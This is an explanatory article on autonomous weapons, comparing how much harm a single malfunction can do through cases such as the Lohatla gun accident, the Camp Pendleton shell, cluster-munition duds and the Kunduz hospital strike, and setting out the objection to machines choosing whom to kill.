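# Autonomous weapons: the harm one malfunction can do, and the objection to machines deciding to kill

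## What an autonomous weapon is and what can go wrong with it

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Some are decades old, such as the guns on warships that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Newer ones include small aircraft that search an area for a target and dive into it. Opponents fear what these weapons could do when they malfunction, and many also object to a machine deciding who dies even when it works perfectly. Governments have discussed rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

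The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American military, defines them as weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. By this definition, a drone with nobody aboard is not autonomous if a pilot on the ground makes every decision about targets. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

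The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition and explains the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it has not chosen the particular object or person it hits, and probably does not know when or where it will strike. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a missile that steers itself to a target someone picked is outside the definition.

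In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group of government experts that prepared the text had produced a draft the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target. Without that last provision, a state could argue that programming a weapon to attack a certain model of tank amounts to a human choice of target.

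### Three kinds of human control

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts machines by what a person can do while they are running.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Soldiers say that such a weapon has a "human in the loop". In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) gives the example of the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch it, usually based on long-range radar data because the other aircraft is out of sight, and the missile then uses its own radar to find and hit that aircraft.

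A supervised machine keeps working unless a person stops it, so the human is said to be "on the loop". One example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel, a brake and an attentive person behind them. A military example is the close-in weapon system, a gun that defends ships and bases. Normally an operator picks out the incoming missiles or planes and fires. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer picks the targets and fires. An override switch stops it.

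With other machines, nobody can correct a mistake in time. A thermostat in an empty house is one example, since the owner learns how it behaved only after coming home. A military example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. This is a single-use flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target, in the Harpy's case a radar, and then dives into it. Its operators need to know only roughly where the radars might be, and they may be unable to recall it after launch.

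These labels depend on circumstances as much as on hardware. If the owner of the thermostat can watch and adjust it from a phone, it becomes a supervised machine for as long as she is watching. Scharre also warns that a steering wheel gives a passenger only the illusion of control when the car is moving at highway speed through dense traffic. The Department of Defense's definition accounts for this by requiring that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that works too slowly is not enough. Approval is likewise only a formality if the person giving it sees too little of the situation to judge it.

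### Mines, ship guns and the weapons in dispute

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone having chosen that person as a target. It is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though an unsophisticated one. The definition also covers close-in guns in automatic mode, certain loitering munitions, and the systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming projectiles. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive.

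Homing missiles are harder to classify. Horowitz observes that if homing in on a target counts as selecting it, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The United States classifies these missiles by what the operator selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it so that its seeker will probably find only the chosen target. That target may be a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank, wherever it may appear, is not enough.

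Disagreements over the definition partly explain why sources conflict on whether autonomous weapons exist. Scharre and Horowitz both wrote in 2016 that they generally did not, though both treated the Harpy as a likely exception. The ICRC now says their use in war is a reality. Ten years of weapons development also explain part of the difference.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban a ship's missile defences. Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who could step in. Many of these weapons also cannot move. Removing these limits creates a problem because whoever activates the weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Unlike a warship, a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may no longer be a military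 target by the afternoon. The wider and longer the search, the more such changes the commander has to foresee.

Targeting people is harder still, because a soldier may be wounded or surrender after the weapon is activated but before it strikes. The laws of war then protect him, but recognising surrender requires an understanding of the situation that no general target profile provides. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC therefore proposes to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticises that summer's UN draft for omitting both a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence and a rule limiting the others to plainly military objects.

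### A broken munition, a wrong target and a wrong use

People say a weapon has "gone wrong" in three very different situations. The simplest is a physical failure, as when a shell bursts in the barrel, or a bomb lands without exploding and endangers whoever finds it. The cause is a faulty part and is unrelated to how the weapon selects targets.

A mechanically sound weapon can also attack the wrong thing. The Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. This debate requires a broad definition of malfunction as any behaviour the operators did not intend, whether it comes from a broken part, a software error, a misread scene or enemy interference.

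Scharre gives several examples of how such behaviour gets past the people who build and test a machine. One comes from a retired Air Force general, who said on television in 2007 that eight American F-22 fighters lost the use of all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew where the line was, but the tests had missed what the software would do there.

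Part of the problem is the number of errors in large programs. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors in its code. Most would presumably have nothing to do with firing a weapon, but engineers cannot test every combination of conditions to find the few that do.

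Systems that learn from examples can make mistakes that no person would make. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which an image-recognition program labelled pictures of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The programs of that time are long out of date, but a weapon's operator who expects human-like mistakes will still not foresee errors of this kind. In war, an enemy will also try to cause errors by jamming sensors, setting out decoys or breaking into the software, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

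In the remaining situation, the weapon works as its designers intended but a person misuses it. Horowitz notes that a Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on the roof of a school or on a military base. An officer who launches one knowing that the city's radars are on schools cannot blame a malfunction. If the officer had checked carefully and had no reason to expect a school there, the same strike would be closer to an unintended engagement. The difference lies in what the people involved knew and intended.

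Confusing these situations leads to bad inferences. For example, the share of shells that fail to explode can't be used to estimate how often a targeting program picks the wrong vehicle. A massacre that a commander ordered and a working weapon carried out is not evidence about malfunctions.

### Two claims about autonomous weapons

The first claim is that a malfunction in an autonomous weapon could kill far more people than a defective shell. A shell can go off only once, but an autonomous weapon with many rounds that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can keep attacking buses until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. The harm it could do in that time is its damage potential. Weapons of the same type also run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. When one cause makes many machines fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Soldiers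 make terrible mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands would make exactly the same one.

Scharre's claim is about how much harm one accident can do. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. Horowitz reports a stronger argument from the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others, who expect machines to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do because machines do not get tired or take revenge. Scharre and Arkin could both be right. A military that adopted such weapons might cause fewer wrongful deaths in most years, then have one accident that killed more people than any human error could have.

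The second claim is that a machine-decided kill is wrong even when nothing malfunctions. The ICRC speaks of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", and many opponents add that such a death offends human dignity. Whether a machine decides anything is open to dispute. In its paper on the law, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both statements can be true because they concern different decisions. A person decides to attack a certain kind of target in a certain area, and the machine's processing determines which particular truck or man it hits. A machine-decided kill is a death in which a machine, and no person, chose the particular target.

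Defenders of simple autonomous munitions can reply that this overstates the difference. Horowitz sees little difference between such a weapon and a guided missile, or arguably even a bullet, as long as the person launching it has enough information. He worries more about armed drones that patrol and search, where the machine does more to tell targets apart.

Either claim can be true without the other. The first would not apply to a weapon that never malfunctioned, but people could still object to a machine deciding to kill. A general who sees nothing wrong in principle with a machine picking targets may still refuse to use one that could attack his own troops.

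### Accepting a machine's choice, and moral risk

A government that permits a fully autonomous weapon agrees in advance to let a machine decide to kill, with no one approving each death. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a program proposes a target and an operator approves it. If the operator has really examined the target, a person has made the decision. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. If an operator approves within seconds whatever the program proposes, the machine has in effect made the decision. A government could therefore forbid fully autonomous weapons and still have machines deciding whom to kill.

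Moral risk is the chance that a choice is seriously wrong, as distinct from the chance that it causes harm. Suppose trials show convincingly that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers would on the same mission. The defence minister then has good reason to expect less harm, but she may still think there is a one-in-five chance that letting a machine decide who dies is gravely wrong. That one-in-five chance is the moral risk. Further trials would not reduce it, because they measure how often the weapon hits the wrong people, and her doubt is about whether a machine should decide to kill even the intended targets.

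## Conventional failures: a shell, cluster munitions and the Lohatla gun

Whether a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could kill far more people than a defective shell depends partly on how many people a defective shell can kill. An ordinary artillery shell rarely kills many, but some other conventional weapons are much worse. Cluster munitions leave behind unexploded bomblets that kill people decades later, and in 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun with a broken part killed nine soldiers in a single burst.

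### How an artillery shell fails

An artillery shell is a steel case full of explosive, with a fuze in its nose that sets the explosive off. If the fuze never works, the shell is a dud, which may still explode when someone moves it. If the fuze works too soon, the shell explodes inside the gun or above whatever lies under its path. A shell with a working fuze can also fall short, for example because the crew loaded too little propellant, and explode among people closer to the gun, who may be infantry from the same army.

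A fuze has to keep the shell from exploding during years of storage and transport, then make it explode seconds after firing. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, explains how US Navy engineers do this. The main charge needs a strong shock to set it off. The detonator that provides the shock contains a small amount of a much more sensitive explosive, which heat or static electricity could set off by accident. A solid barrier separates the detonator from the rest, so that such an accident doesn't set off the main charge. Arming the fuze means moving the barrier out of the way. Some electronic fuzes have no barrier and arm by charging a capacitor, which stores the energy for firing.

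The barrier must not move until the shell has left the gun. Janow, who then ran the US Army's fuze office, lists two rules for this in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, and it may arm only after sensing physical conditions that occur during and after a launch. In an artillery shell, these conditions are typically the violent acceleration of firing and the spin from the grooves in the barrel. Dropping a shell on a concrete floor jolts it but does not make it spin, so the safety feature that depends on spin still holds.

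Even after launch, a delay keeps the fuze from arming until the shell is far enough away that an explosion would not endanger the crew. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, illustrates the rule with two cars travelling at 50 miles per hour. If the safe gap is five car lengths, a fuze that arms after 5.1 lengths is acceptable, but one that arms after three is not.

American fuzes must meet a military standard, MIL-STD-1316. Edition E, the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows the safety system to fail in no more than one fuze in a million before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. While the shell is still in the barrel, one fuze in ten thousand may arm, but the limit for explosions remains one in a million. Between the muzzle and the safe distance, one in a thousand may arm too soon, and the risk of an explosion must be "as low as practical".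 A fuze that arms early will not explode unless something also sets off the detonator. The standard also forbids designs in which one faulty part could defeat the safety system before arming begins. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) has since replaced edition E, and Lalbahadur lists the clause on failure rates among those that changed, saying it now requires additional evaluation.

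Making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable, and the two aims sometimes conflict. Fowler gives one accidental explosion in a million as the acceptable limit, but his target for reliability is only up to 99.5 per cent, so engineers accept about five duds per thousand even under the strictest target. They would much rather have a dud than an early burst. This protects the soldiers who carry and fire the shell but endangers anyone who later walks where it fell.

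### The shell that burst over Interstate 5

On 18 October 2025 the US Marines celebrated their 250th anniversary with a demonstration at Camp Pendleton, their base in southern California. They set up six howitzers on a beach to fire 155 mm shells over Interstate 5, the motorway between Los Angeles and San Diego, into a training area. According to Fortune (2026), the first round, fired at 1:46 p.m., exploded in flight.

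The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation* (2026) attributed the burst to a fuze malfunction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'One in a million' malfunction rained shrapnel onto 5 Freeway* (2026), the shell's electronic fuze should have set it off at a predetermined point, but it exploded 453 metres up, about a kilometre from the gun. Fragments hit a Highway Patrol car and a motorcycle but injured nobody. California's governor had closed 17 miles of the motorway for the firing, a precaution that the White House criticised at the time. Task & Purpose's *'One-in-a-million' malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode* reports that the Marines had rehearsed the day before by firing 30 shells over the same road while it was open to traffic.

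The investigators never established why the fuze failed. They ruled out negligence by the crews and a collision with a drone, and found no trace of a bird on the fragments. They noted that the guns stood unusually close together, some only 10 to 15 feet apart. According to KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion* (2026), they suspected that firing so many guns in such a small space had caused electromagnetic interference, but could not test this. They also asked whether the Secret Service had been jamming electronic signals to protect the vice president, who was attending. The White House Military Office told them it had taken no such measures.

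The investigators described the fuze as having a one-in-a-million risk of failure. That figure is the manufacturer's production tolerance, not a measure of how often the fuze has failed in use. The only other malfunction on record happened in 2017, when a shell struck something in flight. Two early bursts would fit a rate of one in a million only if gunners had fired about two million of these fuzes. Doug Krugman, a retired Marine officer, told KPBS that this type works correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which is consistent with a much higher failure rate. The fuze standard also sets a limit of one in a million, but that limit mainly protects people near the gun, and this shell had probably passed the safe distance before it burst.

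With traffic on the road, the fragments might have killed several people. A shell bursting above a crowded grandstand could kill dozens. But the weapon's design sets a limit on the harm before anyone fires it. The shell contains one explosive charge, and its fragments are dangerous only within a certain distance. A second shell would have burst early only if a crew had loaded and fired it and its fuze had failed too.

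People could also intervene between shots. The California Highway Patrol's *CHP produces incident report after artillery round from Camp Pendleton prematurely detonated* records that officers told the Marines about the falling metal, and the Marines cancelled the remaining fire over the motorway. The Marines had 120 shells available for the demonstration. If the crowded guns did cause the malfunction, the same interference could have affected more of those shells' fuzes, which would have been a common-mode failure, but the crews could still have ended it by not firing.

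### Cluster munitions

None of this reassurance applies to cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Each bomblet has its own fuze, and armies use so many that even a low dud rate leaves thousands unexploded on the ground.

The M85 bomblet seemed to offer a technical solution. It has an impact fuze and a self-destruct mechanism that should explode the bomblet if the fuze fails. Several manufacturers and governments argued from test results that bomblets with such a backup failed less than 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Some governments therefore wanted a planned treaty on cluster munitions to exempt these bomblets.

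*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares the test results with findings from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the bomblet in 2006. The dud rates were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three sites with enough data for a firm figure, and well above 1 per cent at other sites. These rates exclude cases in which a whole container failed to open correctly, so the number of unexploded bomblets was higher than they imply.

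Three sites are a small sample, and the study's publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, clears mines and opposes exemptions for such weapons. But the three results are similar, and one of the researchers was chief scientist of Norway's military research establishment. The study also explains in detail how the bomblets failed, which makes the results easier to believe.

Testers usually work on hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always functions, so they learn little about the backup, a self-destruct mechanism. In war, bomblets also land in mud and vegetation. Many are old, and tired crews make mistakes when firing them. The M85 also depends on spin to arm. More propellant makes the bomblets spin faster, and too much spin can break parts of the fuze. King and colleagues found other duds that had been damaged before they finished arming, by collisions or by the explosion of a neighbouring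 bomblet. The impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism depend on the same arming process, so a single dent could disable both, and the backup was much less independent than it appeared.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* estimates that if only 1 per cent of all the bomblets used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained. That implies some four million bomblets. At the 10 per cent failure rate that King and colleagues found for the M85, the same number would have left about 400,000 duds. This is an illustration and not a count, because Israel used several types of bomblet, but the American-made ones without a self-destruct mechanism failed more often than the M85.

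Duds from old wars still kill and injure people. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) recorded 57 casualties from remnants worldwide in 2024, in eight countries. One was Lebanon, 18 years after the 2006 war, although some of the remnants there may date from other conflicts. Another was Laos, which the United States stopped bombing in 1973.

The total was far higher in 2025, when cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* ranks this as the third-highest annual toll on record, after a peak of 1,172 in 2022. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the casualties, and about two-fifths were children.

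Attacks caused 946 of the casualties in 2025, and a bomblet that explodes in a street during an attack has usually worked as designed, so most of these casualties are not evidence about malfunctions. Remnants caused the other 117, as well as 57 in 2024, for a total of 174 in two years. At that rate, duds would have harmed more than 4,000 people over half a century. The real figure could be much higher. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2019* (2019) gives 21,764 recorded casualties and estimates of 56,000 to 86,000 since the 1960s, but these totals combine attacks and remnants.

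The number of people duds will still harm depends largely on how quickly clearance teams remove them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) describes how cuts in American aid disrupted clearance in Southeast Asia and reduced it in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Armies are also leaving new duds. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026, Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and Russia and Ukraine are still using them.

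Cluster munitions therefore show that conventional failures are not always small. A cheap fuze that fails one time in ten can harm more people than almost any single accident if an army uses it by the million. But these casualties come a few at a time, over decades, and each dud harms only the people near it when it explodes. Scharre's argument is about single accidents, so duds are of little use in judging the risk of a sudden disaster, although a government that wanted to minimise total deaths might well worry more about them.

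### The gun at Lohatla

A sudden disaster happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. The minister of defence gave parliament the first official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). An air defence battery had lined up eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way. Each gun had two 35 mm barrels and a crew of four. The targets that day were on the ground, 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. Earlier that week another battery had carried out the same exercise without trouble, firing between 500 and 800 rounds from each of its eight guns.

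The gun has two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within limits that a computer enforces. In manual mode, the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrels so they cannot move sideways. All eight guns were in manual mode.

Soon after the firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left until it pointed along the line, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 explosive shells. The shells hit the next gun and killed or injured people at every gun beyond it. Nine soldiers died, five men and four women, and another 15 were injured.

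Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes Lekota as telling parliament it took an eighth of a second, but the published text of his statement has "under a second". *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Fifteen shots in an eighth of a second would mean 7,200 a minute from one barrel, which seems far too fast for a cannon of this size. The burst probably lasted longer, but even two seconds would have given the other crews no real chance to take cover.

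Some people suspected the computer because the gun had a computerised mode. ITWeb, the South African technology news site Engelbrecht wrote for, ran a story headlined "Did software kill soldiers?" Lekota asked journalists not to speculate until the investigators had finished.

In January 2008 he presented the findings of a military board of inquiry (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). The cause was mechanical, a broken connection between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The police investigation also ruled out a software fault, according to Engelbrecht, and both inquiries concluded that nobody had been negligent.

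The board's technical committee learned that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to correct the fault. When the army inspected its 48 guns of this type, it found sheared pins in ten. Army Technology, a trade publication, calls this a design flaw. The army took the guns out of service, and the board recommended a redesign to make them safer to handle.

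Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, did not accept that the accident was purely mechanical. He told Engelbrecht he was sure someone had been negligent. He believed the crew had not fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. Young was not part of the inquiry and was relying on the information then available. His explanation is compatible with the board's, since the broken connection could have made the gun swing with no end-stops in place to stop it.

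Lohatla shows that a fast-firing weapon can kill many people before anyone understands what is happening, and that the toll depends heavily on circumstances. The guns stood in a row, so a single burst along the row endangered nearly everyone. But the gun fired at most 20 rounds, though a magazine held 137. A longer burst would probably have killed more people.

The ten sheared pins are evidence that a flaw can spread through a fleet unnoticed. The South African army had used these guns since 1991, and about a fifth of them had the same damage when it finally inspected them. But the ten guns did not all swing round at the same time, because metal parts wear at different speeds depending on how crews use and maintain them. An army that investigates the first accident properly therefore has time to find the other damaged guns. It would have much less time if the flaw were in software and identical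 weapons met the triggering conditions on the same day.

A crew aimed the Lohatla gun at a target on the range, a part broke, and the barrel happened to stop in line with other soldiers. No sensor detected them and no program compared them with a target profile, so the machine did not choose them as targets. An autonomous weapon that mistook gun crews for the enemy would be more dangerous, because it would aim at them and might follow them if they ran. The accident is therefore evidence about the speed of runaway fire, but not about whether machines should decide to kill.

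### A human error in Kunduz

A fair comparison with autonomous weapons should also include the mistakes people make with working weapons. People sometimes attack the wrong targets, with far worse results in some cases than at Lohatla. On 3 October 2015, for example, American forces attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders.

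The attacking aircraft was an AC-130U gunship, which supports ground troops with heavy guns. CENTCOM, the US military headquarters responsible for the region, reports in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* (2016) that the intended target was an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital, and that the hospital roughly matched that building's description. The crew and the soldiers on the ground communicated badly, and both believed throughout that the aircraft was firing at the right place.

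MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its no-strike list, a database of places that its forces must not attack. The crew did not have ready access to the list during the strike, and they could not see a red cross or similar symbol on the building at night. The investigators blamed a combination of human errors, faulty procedures and equipment failures, and found that fatigue contributed. The American commander in Afghanistan rejected several of their findings in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), saying they concerned matters unrelated to the direct cause of the strike.

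The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. At about 2:19, people at the hospital began telling American officials that it was under attack. The messages passed through several levels of command, and at first it was unclear who was attacking. The special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the strike at about 2:38, nineteen minutes after the first warning. The investigators found that at least 30 people had died. Doctors Without Borders puts the number at 42, including 14 of its staff, but the US government has not independently verified that figure.

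Nobody meant to attack a hospital, so the strike was an unintended engagement, but it was not a machine-decided kill. Faulty equipment contributed to the confusion, but people looked at a building, judged it to be the target and decided to fire. The military could therefore examine what each of them had done. It identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might justify discipline, and its measures ranged from retraining to removal from command. The investigators did not call the strike a war crime, a term that CENTCOM says is usually reserved for intentional acts. The military also changed its procedures, and aircraft systems now carry the no-strike list from the start of a mission.

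The Kunduz attack weakens the argument that autonomous weapons are uniquely dangerous. Trained people chose the target, other people had the authority to stop the attack, and the crew still repeated the same mistake for half an hour. A machine with ready access to the no-strike list might have avoided it. But the mistake was confined to one crew and one building. It arose from a particular set of messages that night, and a gunship over another city would have had no reason to make it at the same time.

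## One targeting error in four anti-radar weapons

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons to show how far a machine could spread a mistake before anyone stopped it. All four could use the same sensor and recognition program, so one error in the program would affect them all. But the harm would differ greatly, because the weapons differ in how long they search, how much ammunition they carry and whether a person approves each attack.

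An anti-radar weapon homes in on a radar's radio waves. Air forces use such weapons to blind an enemy's air defences before their other aircraft arrive. Two of the four weapons exist, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy loitering munition. The other two are hypothetical drones that would fire missiles similar to HARM and then fly home. Only one of these drones needs an operator's approval for every attack.

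Scharre describes the error only in general terms, as the program mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy targets. Suppose, for example, that the program mistakes a common type of airport radar for part of the enemy's air defences.

### What each weapon could hit

The high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) flies for about four and a half minutes. A pilot has to launch it at a known or likely radar, because its seeker covers only a small area and has little time to search. An airport is in danger only if it lies inside that area while the seeker is on, for instance because it is near the military radar the pilot aimed at. In that case, one missile destroys one wrong radar. Someone has to fire each further missile, so the pilot can stop as soon as the mistake is discovered.

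A Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, and it searches a wide area, so it is much more likely to come across an airport. But it has only one warhead and destroys itself in the attack, so it cannot hit a second airport. Scharre concludes that the Harpy has the greater damage potential, although either weapon can destroy at most one radar. The Harpy's longer search mainly raises the chance of a wrong attack and the number of places where one might happen.

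The maximum harm rises if the operators launch many Harpies together. Suppose twenty are in the air when the first one hits an airport. The operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall the other nineteen, some of which could keep searching for another two hours.

The drone that needs approval would search as widely as a Harpy. When it found a radar, it would send an operator the details, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings. Sending these does not take much bandwidth. An operator who saw a terminal and parked airliners would refuse the attack. If she missed them and approved it, the drone would fire one missile with a short flight and a narrow field of view. After learning of the mistake, she could reject every similar target.

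The drone that attacks on its own would hit the first airport and then search for the next. Depending on its design, it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and fly thousands of miles. It would attack every radar of that type it found until it ran out of missiles.

The two drones make the best comparison because they could have the same airframe, software and missiles, and differ only in whether a person approves each attack. HARM and the Harpy differ in endurance as well as in who picks the target, so it is hard to tell how much of the added risk comes from autonomy. Scharre's view that autonomy by its nature increases damage potential rests mostly on the two drones, though neither exists. It also depends on the operator knowing enough to make a real decision, a condition he puts in a footnote.

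The weapons also differ in what the person launching them can judge. A pilot firing a HARM can consider whether that particular radar is in a city and how close civilians are. Someone launching a Harpy or the autonomous drone can only judge whether attacking radars anywhere in that area is acceptable. Because a Harpy can't be recovered, launching one is a decision to use force. A drone that can return could patrol a border during a crisis, before any fighting. If it then attacked a real enemy radar, it might start a war that no government had decided on, even though its recognition program had worked perfectly.

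### How much harm before someone stops it

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard, the time between a failure and its correction, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's reach. Inherent hazard means how powerful the weapon is and what kind of target it attacks. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people puts civilians in more danger than one that targets tanks or radars.

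Three of these factors give a rough upper limit on the number of wrong attacks. If a weapon carries A missiles, makes r attacks per minute and keeps going for T minutes before someone stops it, then

wrong attacks ≤ the smaller of A and r × T

This formula simplifies Scharre's list and is not his own. It omits the warhead and the type of target, which determine how much harm each attack does. It also omits reach, which matters because a drone cannot hit six airports if only two are within range.

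Suppose an autonomous drone has six missiles and attacks once every two minutes. If an operator stops it after five minutes, r × T is 2.5, but the drone can make three wrong attacks if the first comes at the start, with the others at two and four minutes. It fires its sixth missile at ten minutes, so stopping it after that prevents no attacks, and the limit is its ammunition.

If 200 such drones shared the flaw and all began to fail together, they could make up to 600 wrong attacks if operators stopped every drone within five minutes, and 1,200 if nobody stopped any. This is an extreme case, since all of them would have to find enough airports at once. If one drone reached an airport an hour before the others, an order grounding the fleet could limit the total to three attacks. After Lohatla, the South African army had this kind of time to find the ten broken pins.

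Correcting an error in time takes more than an off switch. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four conditions for a timely intervention: there is some delay between the machine's output and its effect, the system's state is visible, people are paying attention, and they can correct the problem. As automation improves, people tend to watch less closely and lose practice at taking over. Williams and Yampolskiy think autonomous weapons fail in the same ways as other AI systems but are more dangerous, because a machine built to kill can do far more harm in an accident.

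An accident with an unarmed boat in California in June 2025 illustrates the last condition. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post, quotes the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support vessels were towing self-driving military boats out to sea with their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of them a message that disabled its safety lock, and it went into autonomous mode. In that mode it was programmed to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to its towboat. It sped off, veered from side to side and capsized the towboat. The towboat's captain, who had never had a way to take control of the self-driving boat, was in the water when it turned and came back at speed. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out.

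The incident took three minutes. Several people could see exactly what was happening, but they still had to stop the boat by getting in its way. The armed drone in the example above would have fired two missiles in that time. The boat's makers later added a physical button to block accidental commands. Reuters reported in August 2025 that in a separate Navy test, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were still trying to fix a software glitch.

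### A thousand weapons with one flaw

The average number of failures is a poor guide to the danger of a common-mode failure. Suppose a military has 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target each day.

If the weapons fail independently, as they might because of worn parts, about one fails per day on average. None fails on roughly 37 per cent of days, and exactly one fails on another 37 per cent. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million.

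Now suppose that a single software flaw causes all the failures, and that the conditions that trigger it arise on one day in a thousand. On that day, all 1,000 weapons fail. The average is still one failure per day, so an official who compared the fleets by that figure would rate them equally safe.

Experience would also mislead the official. The fleet with worn parts would have at least one failure on most days, and its engineers would soon look for the cause. The fleet with the software flaw would have about a 69 per cent chance of going a year without a failure, so its commanders should expect such a year whether or not a disaster is coming.

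Scharre also points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces would lead to hundreds of such attacks if the weapons encountered friendly forces a few million times during a war. Policymakers might reasonably think a weapon safe if tests showed that chance, so he wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type that are operating at the same time.

Civilian fleets already fail in this way. In spring 2026, more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle of fast-moving traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Baidu runs hundreds of these taxis in Wuhan, so many of them may have kept running.

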